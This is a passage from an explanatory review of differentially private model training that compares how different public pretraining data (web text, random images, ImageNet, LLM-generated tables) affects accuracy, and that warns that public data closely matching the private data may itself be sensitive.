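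On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, DP-MixMin lowered perplexity from 14.1 to 12.2 at ε = 1. With the equal mixture, relaxing the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 5 made almost no difference. Here the privacy unit was a single example.

Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune a randomly initialised model on either text dataset, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from matching, though we can for X-rays. They also compared mixtures of the Common Pile only with each other, so we don't know whether a model pretrained on a tailored mixture would beat a larger model, pretrained on far more text, that a company could download.

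Chen and colleagues contrast their gains at GPT-2 Medium size with the vanishing gains of selective pretraining, but the two comparisons differ. In the email experiments of Yu and colleagues, the larger model could be pretrained on a small amount of well-matched text or on several times as much ordinary text. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, every mixture had the same number of tokens, so using better-matched text didn't mean using less text.

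### Public data that contain no people

Random images are at the other extreme, because they resemble no private photograph. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) used abstract pictures from an untrained image generator. They trained a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. Starting from this network instead of random weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.7 points without noise and by 12.5 points with the noise needed for ε = 1.

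They compare their full method with others that use real public images:

| Public data for CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (De and colleagues) | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| Random images | 72.3% | 85.3% |
| 4% of CIFAR-10 itself | 72.1% | – |
| ImageNet | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| JFT | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The first three rows use the same network, and some of the difference comes from the much larger networks in the last two. Random pictures did as well as 2,000 real images that matched the private task. ImageNet photographs gave almost 23 points more at ε = 1, so on this benchmark most of the benefit of public pretraining came from real images of similar objects.

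The benefit was smaller on medical images. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, Tang and colleagues gained two to three points over private training from scratch. On ImageNet, they trained only a final layer on features from a network pretrained on computer-generated textures. They reached 39.4% at ε = 8, about the same as the 39.2% that Sander's team reached, but each run needed one processor instead of 32.

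Suitable public data is harder to find for tables, because a hospital's columns may not appear in any public table. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) had language models generate a substitute from only a description of the private table, with its column names, types and allowed values. The models either wrote rows themselves or proposed which columns influence which, and with what probabilities, so that a program could sample rows. Hod and colleagues then pretrained a classifier on the generated rows and fine-tuned it privately on the real ones.

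On a Spanish disability survey with 1,469 records, pretraining on an earlier edition of the same survey raised AUC by 19 points at ε = 1, and pretraining on rows written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it by 17. On a workplace survey of similar size, invented data often did better than the earlier edition. On 23,006 US census records, neither real nor invented public data helped, but both did when the team kept only 5% of the records, so the benefit again depended on private data being scarce.

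Some of the invented rows may reflect memorized data more than general knowledge. Hod and colleagues chose private surveys published in April 2024, after the training cutoffs of some of the models, but earlier editions of those surveys had been online for years.

They also found that a public dataset's overall resemblance to the private data was a poor guide to its usefulness. One comparison dataset sampled each column separately from its distribution in the private table. By the standard measures, it was closer to the private disability survey than the earlier edition was, yet pretraining on it gave almost no gain, because sampling the columns separately destroys the relationships between them that a classifier has to learn. The X-ray experiments fit this finding, since every mixture contained the same images and only the labels changed.

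### Similarity and harmlessness

Bao and Bindschaedler observe in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* that as the pretraining data become more similar to the private data, results are expected to improve, but the assumption that the pretraining data aren't sensitive becomes more doubtful.

The experiments on medical images support this. The best public data that Gu and colleagues found for X-rays and skin lesions were other images from the same private collection. A hospital could use such images only if some of its patients gave up their protection. Chen and colleagues used CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which are scans of real patients, as public data. Access to MIMIC-CXR requires credentialing and a signed data use agreement. Berrada and colleagues had treated the same two collections as private. A hospital that used DP-MixMin with these collections as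 public data would give the patients in them no protection.

Methods that search for the closest public data may increase the privacy risk from pretraining. A classifier trained to recognise private emails gives its highest scores to the web pages that look most like private correspondence. Some of those pages may be correspondence that somebody posted without asking the people in it, like the chat-room log in GPT-2's training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy guarantee covers the emails and not the web text, and suggest applying differential privacy to the pretraining as well.
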